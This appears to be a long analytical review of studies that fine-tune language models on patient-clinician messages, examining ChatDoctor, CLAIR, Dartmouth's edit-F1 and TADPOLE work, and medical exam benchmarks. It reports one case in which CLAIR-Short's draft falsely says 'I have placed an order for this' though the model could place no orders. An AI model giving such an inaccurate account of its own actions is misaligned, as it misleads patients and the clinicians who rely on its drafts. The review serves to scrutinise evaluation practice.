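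The paper compares this version with ChatGPT on questions about mpox, ear inflammation and the drug Daybue. ChatGPT didn't recognise "mpox", while ChatDoctor named relevant tests. ChatGPT also didn't recognise Daybue, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in March 2023 for Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. ChatDoctor correctly explained what the drug was for. Both systems answered the question about ear inflammation, but Li and colleagues judged ChatDoctor's treatment advice more specific.

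The Daybue answer is very unlikely to have come from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues posted the first version of their paper two weeks after the drug's approval, so the consultations they had collected almost certainly didn't mention it. The mpox example depends partly on a change of name. The World Health Organization adopted "mpox" in November 2022 to replace "monkeypox", and ChatGPT could have learned a good deal about the disease under its old name.

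A fair test of the fine-tuning would give ChatGPT the same retrieved passages, or compare ChatDoctor with and without the passages. If ChatGPT could also answer correctly from the passages, training on doctors' conversations would not explain ChatDoctor's correct answers. The conversations might still help a model explain retrieved information to a patient, but the three examples don't test that.

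These questions are also easier for a search program than most patients' messages. A question about Daybue already contains the right search term, but when someone describes a new rash and swollen glands, the model must first work out which diseases to look up. If it misses the likely disease, the search may return accurate passages about something else. The database could help because the model can compare the patient's symptoms with its entries, but the model still has to choose the right entry.

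### Reading the published replies

When Li and colleagues comment on their examples, they often judge success by agreement with the doctor. Risk to the patient is a better measure, and it sometimes gives a different ranking.

| Patient's problem | iCliniq doctor | ChatDoctor | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pain on breathing after a shoulder press | Gives advice on when to get immediate help | Leaves out that advice | Advises urgent care |
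| Sudden blurred vision after earlier retinal detachments | Says to rush to emergency care | Says to see an ophthalmologist soon | Raises the possibility of a new detachment |
| Headache behind one eye with a heavy cold | Diagnoses sinusitis, gives no warning signs | Diagnoses sinusitis, gives no warning signs | Suggests tension headache or migraine, lists warning signs |

The patient with pain after the shoulder press, a weightlifting exercise, probably had a strained muscle. Li and colleagues credit ChatDoctor with a diagnosis and treatment closer to the doctor's. But sharp pain when breathing can also come from a collapsed lung or a blood clot in the lung, which need urgent treatment. The doctor covered this possibility by explaining when to get immediate help. ChatDoctor gave similar reassurance but left out this advice, which would protect the patient if the likely diagnosis was wrong.

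ChatGPT was more cautious here. Its advice could send someone with a minor strain to an emergency department unnecessarily, wasting the patient's time and adding to the queue. It would still protect a patient with a collapsed lung better than ChatDoctor's reply. The doctor's answer is the best of the three on this point because it explains how to tell the two apart.

The delay in ChatDoctor's advice on blurred vision could be more serious. A detachment of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, can permanently damage sight if it is treated too late. Someone who has had detachments before and suddenly develops blurred vision needs an eye examination the same day, but a patient who has to arrange an appointment could take "soon" to mean next week. ChatDoctor chose the right kind of specialist, but the most important part of the doctor's reply is the instruction to rush.

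In their caption for this case, Li and colleagues also unfairly criticise ChatGPT for not identifying a cause, although it had raised the possibility of a new detachment. In another caption, on a throat complaint, they credit the doctor with identifying lymph nodes when he had named a tonsil stone. A tonsil stone is a usually harmless lump of hardened debris, whereas swollen lymph nodes often indicate an infection. A reader who relied on the captions would misjudge how well the systems did.

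The project's instructions praise ChatDoctor's headache reply for mentioning sinusitis, as the iCliniq doctor did. ChatDoctor didn't repeat the doctor's false rule about brain tumours, but it listed no warning signs. ChatGPT said that tumours are a very rare cause of headaches and told the patient to seek help right away for vision changes, weakness or numbness.

ChatGPT's reply has nearly 160 words, compared with about 95 in the doctor's and 65 in ChatDoctor's. The warning signs ChatGPT lists probably lowered its BERTScore, because the doctor's reply lists none. The score can't distinguish this useful addition from ChatGPT's advice to rest and drink water.

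Both systems also overlooked the patient's medicines. The patient mentioned taking a "CCB", probably a calcium channel blocker, which doctors most often prescribe for high blood pressure. ChatDoctor suggested decongestant tablets or nasal sprays without mentioning that the tablets can raise blood pressure. ChatGPT suggested ibuprofen or acetaminophen. Ibuprofen can also raise blood pressure, and it can irritate the stomach, which matters because the patient was taking Protonix to reduce stomach acid. A good reply would have asked about blood pressure and stomach problems or recommended acetaminophen alone. The iCliniq doctor avoided the problem by suggesting no medicine.

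ChatDoctor's diagnosis was still better than ChatGPT's in one respect, because it suggested sinusitis, which was reasonable for someone with a heavy cold, while ChatGPT didn't mention the sinuses. ChatDoctor also tended to commit to a likely cause and treatment where ChatGPT recommended a check-up. Li and colleagues say its treatment advice agreed with the doctor's for a patient with back pain, a cough and trouble breathing. A clear plan can be more useful than a list of possibilities, provided the problem is minor.

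Breathing trouble is a good reason to see a doctor, so ChatGPT's suggestion of a check-up was sensible even though it lacked a treatment plan. Fine-tuning may have taught ChatDoctor to sound as decisive as a doctor without teaching it when to be cautious. A handful of examples, chosen by Li and colleagues to illustrate the model's strengths, can't establish how often this happens, but they show that ChatDoctor could omit or weaken urgent advice in replies its developers considered good.

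### The test by Sun and colleagues

Unlike Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with its base model, although they used a different model and different data. They wrote their paper in April 2024 and posted it in March 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a version of Llama 2 that already followed instructions, on ChatDoctor's GenMedGPT-5k collection. They scored the model before and after training, by word overlap on 84 exchanges and by GPT-4's grades on 20.

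| Measure | Base model | Fine-tuned model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0033 | 0.0216 | 0.004 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.182 | 0.221 | 0.007 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.170 | 0.206 | 0.010 |
| METEOR | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4 grade for accuracy, out of 5 | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 grade for comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 grade for helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
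| GPT-4 grade for relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 | 0.69 |

Every word-overlap score rose and every GPT-4 grade fell, but the drops in GPT-4's grades could easily be due to chance. The study therefore did not show that accuracy rose or fell. Sun and colleagues describe a "profound disagreement" between the two kinds of measure, but the differences in GPT-4's grades are too small to support that description.

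The difference in sample size explains part of the contrast. If the same ROUGE-1 gain had come from only 20 exchanges, its p-value would have been about 0.2, and the other four gains wouldn't have been significant either. A fairer comparison would use the same exchanges for all the measures.

The 549% improvement in BLEU that Sun and colleagues report is also less impressive than it looks, because the base model's score was almost zero. The fine-tuned model's score of 0.0216 is still very low. ROUGE-1, which started from a higher baseline, rose by about 22%.

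In the sample replies, both models sometimes wrote an entire dialogue, playing both doctor and patient, which may explain why they scored so poorly. In one case, the reference reply recommends a skin examination and an ultrasound scan. Both models instead began with "Can you tell me more about it?", as if the patient were still speaking, then explained Turner syndrome, a genetic disorder. This can happen when developers give a chat model a question without the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. If that happened here, the setup caused some of the base model's low BLEU score, and correct formatting might have raised it without any training.

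Another reply shows that a model can move closer to the reference without becoming more accurate. The reference suggests a vocal cord polyp (a growth) and recommends examining the throat with a camera and taking a biopsy. The base model listed common causes of hoarseness, including viral infection and overuse of the voice. The fine-tuned model came closer to the reference by suggesting a "vocal cord lesion", but then described it as inflamed or irritated vocal cords, which is a description of laryngitis. For someone who has been hoarse for a few days, the base model's answer is more useful.

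ChatGPT wrote all of GenMedGPT-5k, including the reference replies, using a disease database, although the paper's abstract describes the data as authentic patient-physician conversations. The test questions came from the same collection, so a higher score shows that the fine-tuned model writes more like those synthetic replies. It isn't evidence of how closely the model resembles real doctors or how well it would handle real patients' messages.

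Sun and colleagues probably trained their model too lightly to show what more thorough fine-tuning could do. They used LoRA for one epoch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and cut off examples at 256 tokens, as in the LoRA command in ChatDoctor's instructions. If LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines suggests, Li and colleagues' rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning would correspond to about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA. Sun and colleagues' lower rate may have left the fine-tuned model close to the base model, which would fit the two models' similar replies about Turner syndrome.

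GPT-4 gave the fine-tuned model a higher accuracy grade on four questions, a lower one on seven and the same grade on nine, for a total loss of three points over 20 questions. Sun and colleagues calculated their p-value as if the two sets of grades were unrelated, although both models answered the same questions. Pairing the grades by question gives a 95% confidence interval for the average change from a loss of about 0.5 points per question to a gain of 0.2, so the data are compatible with a moderate loss, no change or a small gain.

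These grades also probably did not measure accuracy separately from relevance. GPT-4 gave 38 of the 40 replies the same grade for both. An answer about the wrong condition might deserve low grades for both, but a relevant answer with a dangerous dose should get a high grade for relevance and a low one for accuracy. Both grades may instead reflect GPT-4's overall assessment of each reply.

A larger version of this test would be easy to run. If the grades varied as much between questions as they did here, about 200 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.15 points. The developers would need to format the questions correctly for both models and use real patients' messages. They would also need clinicians to check a sample of the grades, because if the judge is unreliable, more questions would only give a more precise measure of its biases.

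## Models trained on hospital messages and judged by clinicians

Researchers at two American medical centres fine-tuned models on messages between patients and their clinicians. Physicians rated the models' replies at Vanderbilt, while researchers at Dartmouth used a program to compare the models' replies with clinicians' own. Both teams wanted a model that drafts replies for a clinician to check and send, which is less demanding than answering patients directly.

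### Two models trained on Vanderbilt's messages

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, used messages that patients sent to primary care clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between January 2022 and February 2023. After removing duplicates and identifying details, they had 499,286 pairs of messages and replies. Half of the replies were 162 characters or shorter, about two lines of text.

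The researchers started with LLaMA-65B, a much larger version of the model behind ChatDoctor, and first trained it to follow instructions using GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's 52,000 prompts. They then used LoRA to make two models. CLAIR-Short was trained only on the Vanderbilt messages, while CLAIR-Long was also trained on 5,000 exchanges from an online consultation platform, in which GPT-3.5 had rewritten the doctors' replies as longer, more empathetic explanations.

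The rewritten replies in those 5,000 exchanges made up only 1% of CLAIR-Long's training pairs and roughly 7% of its reply text, but they had a large effect. CLAIR-Long's replies had a median length of 1,593 characters, compared with 200 for CLAIR-Short's. The effect may have been so large because the model saw the rewritten replies last, or because it learned to link them to a particular instruction that the researchers also used in the test. CLAIR-Long wrote more like ChatGPT than like Vanderbilt's doctors. Its replies had a BERTScore F1 of 0.87 against GPT-3.5's and 0.83 against the doctors'.

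For the test, a physician chose ten messages from a later week and reworded them. The messages included a suspected bladder infection, a request for a sleep aid and a cough that might be a drug side effect. The survey had seven replies to each message: three from CLAIR-Short and one each from CLAIR-Long, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the patient's own clinic. Four primary care physicians, who did not know the source of each reply, rated it on a five-point scale for empathy, responsiveness, accuracy and usefulness as a template.

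| Source of the reply | Median length in characters | BERTScore F1 against the doctors' replies | Typical verdict on "accurate" | Typical verdict on "useful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 162 (training data) | – | Neutral | Disagree |
| CLAIR-Short | 200 | 0.85 | Neutral | Disagree |
| CLAIR-Long | 1,593 | 0.83 | Agree | Neutral |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1,591 | – | Agree | Agree |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 2,025 | – | Agree | Agree |

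CLAIR-Short had the higher BERTScore, but the physicians rated CLAIR-Long higher for accuracy, empathy and usefulness (P < 0.001 for each). BERTScore recall was 0.84 for both models, so the difference came from precision, which was 0.87 for CLAIR-Short and 0.82 for CLAIR-Long. CLAIR-Long therefore scored lower for adding material that the doctors' replies didn't have, and the physicians may have preferred its replies partly because of that material.

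CLAIR-Short's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the doctors' own replies on any of the four scales. That is plausible for a model trained to reproduce such replies, but ten messages are too few to show that the two are equally good.

The study can't show whether fine-tuning made the advice more accurate, because Liu and colleagues didn't include the base model (LLaMA-65B after the instruction training). They compared two fine-tuned models only with each other and with ChatGPT, which differs from both in many other ways.

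### What ten messages can support

The low p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Liu and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which assumes that all the ratings are independent, but the four physicians rated the same replies. A stricter test that counts each message only once would give a p-value of 0.002 even if CLAIR-Long had won on all ten. The physicians probably did prefer CLAIR-Long's replies for these messages. But with about one message for each kind of request, we can't tell whether they would prefer its replies for a particular kind, such as refill requests or questions about side effects.

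The choice of messages also limits the result. Liu and colleagues looked for questions that a clinician could answer with little knowledge of the patient. Such questions suit a model that can't read the patient's medical record. One doctor's reply still relied on the patient's recent liver tests.

One of the paper's comparisons favours CLAIR-Short because it compares the best of the model's three replies with a single reply from a doctor. Liu and colleagues report that the best reply beat the doctor's on nine of the ten messages. If all four replies were equally good on average, the best of the three would still beat the doctor's about 75% of the time, and would win on nine or more messages in about a quarter of such studies. The list of the 20 top-rated replies allows a fairer comparison. It includes three of CLAIR-Short's 30 replies and one of the doctors' ten, which is 10% for each. ChatGPT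 wrote 12 of the 20.

The four physicians were co-authors, according to the contributorship statement in Liu and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the same title. They weren't told which system had written each reply, but they could probably tell a two-line reply in a doctor's style from a page-long one from ChatGPT.

A more recent study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), had a stronger design but didn't test fine-tuning on messages. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing each draft's source, and the statistical model accounted for repeated ratings of the same message and by the same clinician. The sample was also larger, but Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues caution that they haven't established clinical safety.

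### Were the longer replies more accurate?

CLAIR-Long's replies were about eight times as long as CLAIR-Short's, so the higher accuracy ratings may partly reflect length. The survey's wording makes this more likely because it combines two judgements, asking physicians whether a reply was "clinically accurate, and soundly answers the patient's question". A correct one-sentence reply could easily get a neutral rating because it explains too little.

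The physicians' comments suggest that this happened. One physician called the doctor's reply about the bladder infection "too simple to be a template". The reply gave reasonable advice, telling the patient to go to a walk-in clinic for a urine test and the right antibiotic, but it ranked 55th of the 70 replies. The longest doctor's reply ranked 7th. It explained hemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron, but it also discussed the patient's own test results, so length may not be why it ranked high.

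Length and quality are hard to separate in other studies too. *CLR-voyance* (2026) presents a model for advising hospital clinicians and reports that raters preferred the longer of two replies in 98.7% of 158 clear verdicts on spine cases. The new model tended to write the longer replies, so raters may have preferred them for their length or their content. On obesity cases, the longer reply won 77.9% of the time overall but only 37% of the time when the new model was compared with GPT-5, so raters don't always favour length.

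Longer answers can mislead people who can't check the content. In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Physicians are probably harder to mislead, at least about conditions they treat often.

Length may also matter mainly when replies are very short. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, had 30 lay people rate replies to questions from Stanford's patient portal. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254, and satisfaction was 3.96 out of 5 for the AI and 3.05 for the clinicians. Longer replies from clinicians tended to get higher ratings, but length made no clear difference among the AI replies. If physicians react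 similarly, CLAIR-Short may have lost points mainly because its replies were as short as those of the doctors it learned from.

CLAIR-Long may still have given better advice, because a longer reply can cover causes, self-care and when to seek further care. Liu and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by having both models write replies of the same length, or by asking the physicians to mark each wrong claim and important omission.

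### Habits that CLAIR learned from the hospital

CLAIR-Short copied at least one kind of sentence that only a clinician can truthfully write. Its reply to the patient with the suspected bladder infection included "I have placed an order for this" and instructions to leave a urine sample at one of the hospital's labs, but the model couldn't place orders. The physicians ranked this reply third of 70, and Liu and colleagues list the order among its improvements on the doctor's reply. They also report finding no hallucinations in the generated replies, but the sentence about the order is one unless the clinician who sends the draft also places the order. If the clinician forgets, the lab will have no order when the patient arrives.

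Some of the model's replies about prescriptions didn't name the drug. Liu and colleagues found the same omission in the doctors' replies and suggest that doctors left out the name because the record system had probably already sent the patient an automatic message with the details. The training data didn't include those messages, so the model learned only from what the doctors wrote. Adding the automatic messages to the training data could fix this, but a developer who looked only at the doctors' replies might not notice they were missing.

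When a patient going to Mexico asked for pills in case of diarrhoea, one of the generated replies recommended ciprofloxacin. Liu and colleagues consider this out of date, citing 2024 guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But as they summarise it, the guidance recommends azithromycin "as an alternative to" the class of drugs that includes ciprofloxacin, so the choice may be less clearly wrong than they imply. They attribute the reply to the Vanderbilt messages, in which some doctors had departed from the guidelines, and some patients had asked for a drug they had taken before or were allergic to azithromycin. A model can learn from such exchanges to recommend ciprofloxacin without learning when there is a good reason to.

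Recent local messages can also contain newer information than a general model's training data. ChatGPT's replies to a patient with COVID-19 didn't mention the antiviral drug Paxlovid, probably because ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021 and the drug became available that December. The patient's doctor asked when the symptoms had started, to find out whether the patient could take Paxlovid.

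CLAIR-Short improved on the doctor's advice in at least one case. The doctor suggested 6 to 9 mg of melatonin for the patient who couldn't sleep. The model's reply suggested 3 to 5 mg and included questions about caffeine, exercise and bedtime routine. The reviewers preferred the model's reply, and one was concerned about the doctor's high dose.

### How the Dartmouth study counts edits

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) trained on fewer conversations than the Vanderbilt team, but they tested their models on 700 messages instead of ten and also tested the base models. They took 146,000 primary care conversations from a rural health system's patient portal and used 144,000 for training. Each example combined the patient's message and the clinician's reply with a summary of the patient's record, including diagnoses, recent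 visits and medicines. They used LoRA to fine-tune three open models of about 8 billion parameters: Llama3-8B, its medical version Aloe-8B, and Qwen3-8B.

They tested the drafts on three sets of messages. SoCPPM has 300 real messages with the replies that clinicians sent at the time. IPPM also has 300 real messages, but four experienced nurses were paid to write new replies as if they had unlimited time. SyPPM has 100 partly synthetic messages, which a primary care physician answered in the same way.

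To compare a draft with the clinician's reply, Seegmiller and colleagues' program splits the reply into sentences. For each sentence, a judge model looks for a passage in the draft that the clinician could keep without rewriting. The program counts a match if there is one and an addition if there isn't. It then removes the matched passages from the draft and counts the remaining sentences as deletions. The scores are

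precision = matches / (matches + deletions)

recall = matches / (matches + additions)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has ten, and two sentences match. Precision is 2/10, recall is 2/4, and edit-F1 is 0.29. The clinician would have to delete eight sentences from the draft and write two new ones.

Edit-F1 is better suited than BERTScore here because its judge is designed to match passages by meaning. It should reject a sentence that tells the patient to keep taking a drug when the clinician wrote to stop. On 50 test examples, the judge's decisions agreed with human annotators' 96% of the time. However, the judge was trained only on drafts from Aloe-8B before fine-tuning, so it may be less reliable on the fine-tuned models' much shorter drafts.

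The score gives every sentence the same weight, so a missing expression of sympathy counts as much as a missing instruction to go to hospital. A correct warning in the draft counts as a deletion if the clinician didn't include it. Clinicians didn't rate the drafts for accuracy, so the study measures only agreement with one clinician's reply.

Fine-tuning moved precision and recall in opposite directions on the IPPM set.

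| Average for the three models | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

A clinician could keep about 7% of an unadapted model's draft and 15% of a fine-tuned model's. But the unadapted drafts contained 26% of what the nurses wanted to say, and the fine-tuned drafts only 16%. These figures imply that the unadapted drafts had nearly four times as many sentences as the nurses' replies, while the fine-tuned drafts had about the same number. Fine-tuning removed a lot of unwanted text, but also some that the nurses wanted. The pattern was the same in the other two sets of messages.

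That trade-off may suit a busy clinician who would rather add a missing sentence than delete several unnecessary ones, but it would be worse in a chatbot for patients because nobody would add the missing information.

*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's news article about the study, says that adapting the models can improve accuracy by 33%. In the paper, this figure refers to drafting performance, measured by overlap with a clinician's reply. A rise in edit-F1 from 0.10 to 0.14 isn't evidence that the medical advice became more accurate.

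### What fine-tuning removed from the drafts

Seegmiller and colleagues also sorted the content of replies into eight themes, which they developed from interviews with physicians and nurses and from real replies. A second model labelled the sentences in every reply and draft. The table shows the share of replies that contain each theme, averaged over the three sets of messages. The last column is for models that went through another stage of training, called TADPOLE, after fine-tuning.

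| Theme | Example | Clinicians | Unadapted | Fine-tuned | TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Praising the patient's efforts | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Symptom questions | Asking where the pain is | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Medication questions | Asking whether the patient takes a drug regularly | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | Explaining a test result | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
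| Medical planning | Recommending a test or treatment | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |
| Logistics | Explaining a clinic policy | 56% | 59% | 38% | 36% |
| Care coordination | Promising to contact the patient later | 45% | 78% | 69% | 83% |
| Safety-net advice | Telling the patient to call if they feel dizzy | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

The unadapted models assessed the problem and proposed a plan in most of their drafts, while clinicians did so much less often. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that this can lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. In an example from Dartmouth's article, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

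After fine-tuning, the models gave assessments and plans at rates close to the clinicians'. Their drafts contained fewer guesses, but the models did not learn to ask the questions needed to make better ones. The drafts were mostly sympathy and promises of further contact, which makes them less likely to contain a wrong diagnosis but may give the patient little help.

Safety-net advice fell from 18% of drafts to 2%. The separate figures for the three sets suggest that the model learned this from the clinicians, even though their average was 22%.

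| Who wrote the replies | Symptom questions | Medication questions | Safety-net advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians at work (SoCPPM) | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Nurses asked to assume unlimited time (IPPM) | 23% | 9% | 7% |
| A physician asked to assume unlimited time (SyPPM) | 79% | 79% | 56% |

The training conversations were of the same kind as those in SoCPPM, where clinicians gave safety-net advice in only 3% of replies. The fine-tuned models' rate of 2% is therefore close to that of clinicians at work, and the models had learned the clinicians' omissions as well as their brevity.

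Many portal messages concern refills or appointments and don't need a warning, so a rate of 3% isn't necessarily bad practice. The nurses and the physician also filled in a form with a separate box for backup plans, which may have prompted them to write more. But the unadapted models included warnings far more often, so some of the warnings that fine-tuning removed were probably useful.

These percentages are approximate. On a 50-sentence test, the labelling model's F1 score was 0.82 overall but only 0.67 for safety-net advice. The 2% for symptom questions may also be too low. On the SyPPM set, the fine-tuned models scored 0.38 for including symptom questions in the same replies as the physician. If that score counts whole replies, at least 18% of those drafts contained such a question, which would make the average over the three sets at least 6%.

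### What preference training restored

TADPOLE starts from the fine-tuned model and uses preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better and one as worse. Seegmiller and colleagues first had the fine-tuned model answer 8,000 of the training messages. A larger model then wrote two new versions of each answer, adding content on one of the eight themes, such as a question about symptoms, in one version and removing content on that theme in the other. The researchers trained the fine-tuned model to make the fuller version more probable relative to the other.

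This added much of what fine-tuning had removed or failed to teach. Safety-net advice rose from 2% of drafts to 25%, symptom questions from 2% to 29% and medication questions from 2% to 20%. Assessments and plans rose by only five percentage points each, so the models kept most of the restraint they had learned from clinicians. The warnings had therefore been missing because of the example replies and the training objective, and a small model could learn to write them.

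Prompting alone achieved part of this. When the researchers described the eight themes in a prompt to the unadapted models, symptom questions rose from 2% to 26% of drafts. But safety-net advice stayed at 18%, and the models still gave an assessment in 94% of drafts and a plan in 79%.

Edit-F1 changed little when TADPOLE restored the questions and warnings. It stayed at 0.14 on the IPPM set. On the replies that clinicians had sent at work, it fell from 0.15 to 0.14, because those replies seldom contain what TADPOLE adds. It rose only on the SyPPM set (from 0.18 to 0.20), where the physician had asked many questions. A developer who chose a model by its agreement with everyday replies would have rejected the version that warns patients more often.

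However, the percentages measure only whether a draft contains a warning, not whether the warning fits the patient's problem or lists the right signs. On the two sets of real messages, TADPOLE's drafts seldom contained safety-net advice in the same cases as the clinicians' replies. Either could be right where they differ, and nobody with medical knowledge has compared them. Seegmiller and colleagues plan to have doctors and patients rate the drafts.

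According to the paper, the team trained only the three small open models. It tested the other three, versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, by prompting them on the partly synthetic messages. News reports overstate how many models the team trained. NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* says the researchers trained six models on the conversations, and Dartmouth's article says they used TADPOLE on six.

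### How much clinicians differ from each other

To estimate how high a good draft could score, Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer the same 40 SyPPM messages and treated each clinician's reply as a draft for each of the others. The average edit-F1 was only 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt describing the themes, scored 0.26 on the full SyPPM set, and the best small model scored 0.25 after preference training.

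A reply by an experienced clinician can score as low as 0.24, so a low score is weak evidence of whether the advice is correct. Agreement with a single doctor is therefore a weak proxy for accuracy, even when replies are compared by meaning rather than shared words, and those scores don't show that the models are as good as clinicians.

Different replies don't always reflect different medical opinions. One patient wrote that they felt weak and not quite themselves. One clinician asked where the weakness was and whether the patient had checked their blood pressure. Another asked about vomiting, weight loss and blood in the stool. Both told the patient to make an appointment and described symptoms that would need emergency care. The clinicians agreed much more often on the themes of a reply, with an average score of 0.62. The messages were vague and partly synthetic, and the group was made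 up of one physician and two nurses, so clinicians with the same job might agree more often on clearer messages.

The clinicians disagreed about safety-net advice. All three left it out in 47% of cases, and in the other 53% at least one included it and at least one didn't. Some clinicians told the researchers that such advice can burden patients more than it helps. That may be true for someone with itchy eyes, but it is harder to defend for someone with sudden weakness. Training a model on replies from all of these clinicians gives it no consistent rule for when to warn patients.

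Local practice is another source of variation. The ophthalmologists in *Editing with AI* often edited drafts to fit their own hospital's procedures and their patients' expectations, so an answer that is right in one clinic may need changes in another.

Clinicians agree more when they judge a specific point than when they write whole replies, but they still often differ. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether replies in HealthBench, a set of health conversations with AI models, met given criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, compared with about 35% if they had marked replies at random with the same overall pass rate. Disagreement was highest on whether a model should seek more information (30.0%) and second highest on emergency referrals (25.8%). Fine-tuning on Dartmouth's replies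 failed to teach, or removed, similar kinds of content.

Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and most of the rest was specific to the case. Removing a few unusual raters from a study would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving raters more of the patient's history might make their judgements more consistent, although these information gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

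## Whether medical fine-tunes know more medicine than their base models

Exam questions have answer keys, so a model can't gain marks by sounding like a doctor. Researchers who have used exams to test whether training a model on medical text adds knowledge have mostly found small gains or none. But most of this evidence comes from models trained on research papers, textbooks and exam questions, and much less comes from models trained on patients' consultations.

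Nearly all of this work uses the same three tests. MedQA has multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA has research questions that a model answers yes, no or maybe after reading a paper's abstract.

### Testing a model against its own base

Small changes in a prompt's layout can alter a model's answers, so a fair comparison between a medical model and its base model needs a prompt chosen separately for each. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models this way. For each model and test, they used practice questions to choose the best of up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to check whether a difference in accuracy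 could be due to chance.

Whether a medical model outperforms its base model can depend on the prompt. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, an extended version of the study, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared the medical model Clinical Camel with its base model, Llama-2-70B, on 11 tests of medical knowledge. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical Camel was significantly better on none of the tests and worse on four. When both had Clinical Camel's best prompt, Clinical Camel was better on six and worse on none. Apart from their worked examples, the two models' best prompts for one of these tests differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

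Ignoring chance further exaggerates the benefit of medical fine-tuning. In their original study, Jeong and colleagues found that the medical models were significantly better than their base models in 9.4% of comparisons without worked examples. That figure rose to 70.5% when they chose prompts only for the medical models and counted any improvement in accuracy as a win.

Developers often skip the comparison with the base model. Clinical Camel's developers, for instance, compared it with GPT-4, a different and much stronger model. Jeong and colleagues reviewed the papers behind seven families of medical language models and found that the developers of four had compared their models with the base models. None had tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

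### ChatDoctor's exam scores

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested ChatDoctor in *PMC-LLaMA*, a paper about their own medical model. The paper also gives scores for LLaMA-7B, the model ChatDoctor is built on.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Trained on these exams first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor | 33.9% | 31.1% | 54.3% | No |
| LLaMA-7B | 44.5% | 48.5% | 73.4% | Yes |

ChatDoctor scored 10 to 19 points lower than the original LLaMA. But the original LLaMA couldn't follow instructions, so Wu and colleagues first trained it on practice questions from all three exams (last column). ChatDoctor had no such practice, and this difference could explain the whole gap. The scores therefore don't show whether training on consultations made the model worse.

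Scores from other papers don't settle whether ChatDoctor knows more medicine than its base model. *DocTalk* (2026) lists previously reported PubMedQA scores of 59.4% for LLaMA-7B and 38.0% for Alpaca-7B. ChatDoctor's 54.3% is about five points below LLaMA's score and 16 above Alpaca's. Alpaca is the better stand-in for ChatDoctor's base model, but the three scores may come from different prompts and test questions. A model could also get about 55% on PubMedQA's expert-labelled questions by always answering yes, so a large gain over Alpaca wouldn't necessarily mean more medical knowledge.

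The AlpaCare paper has the fairest available comparison. It tested ChatDoctor and Alpaca side by side and found mostly similar exam scores, which suggests that fine-tuning on 100,000 consultations neither added nor removed much of the knowledge these exams test. However, both models were weak. On MedQA and MedMCQA, ChatDoctor scored only six to nine points above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A model that starts so low has little knowledge to lose, so the result may not apply to a strong base model.

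### What the larger comparisons tested

The larger head-to-head studies mostly tested models trained on text other than patient-doctor conversations. The table is based on the developers' papers, Jeong and colleagues' list of training data, and *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Biomedicine* (2023).

| Model | Main medical training material | Real consultations? |
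|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor | Online consultations | Yes |
| Zhongjing | Textbooks, hospital records, consultations | Yes |
| Aquila-Med | Medical text from a general pretraining collection, consultations, exam questions | Yes |
| PMC-LLaMA | Papers, textbooks, exam questions with explanations, consultations | Yes |
| Meditron | Papers and clinical guidelines | No |
| BioMistral | Papers | No |
| Med42 | Exam questions, flashcards, other questions and answers | None among the main sources |
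| Clinical Camel | General chats, papers, exam questions | No |
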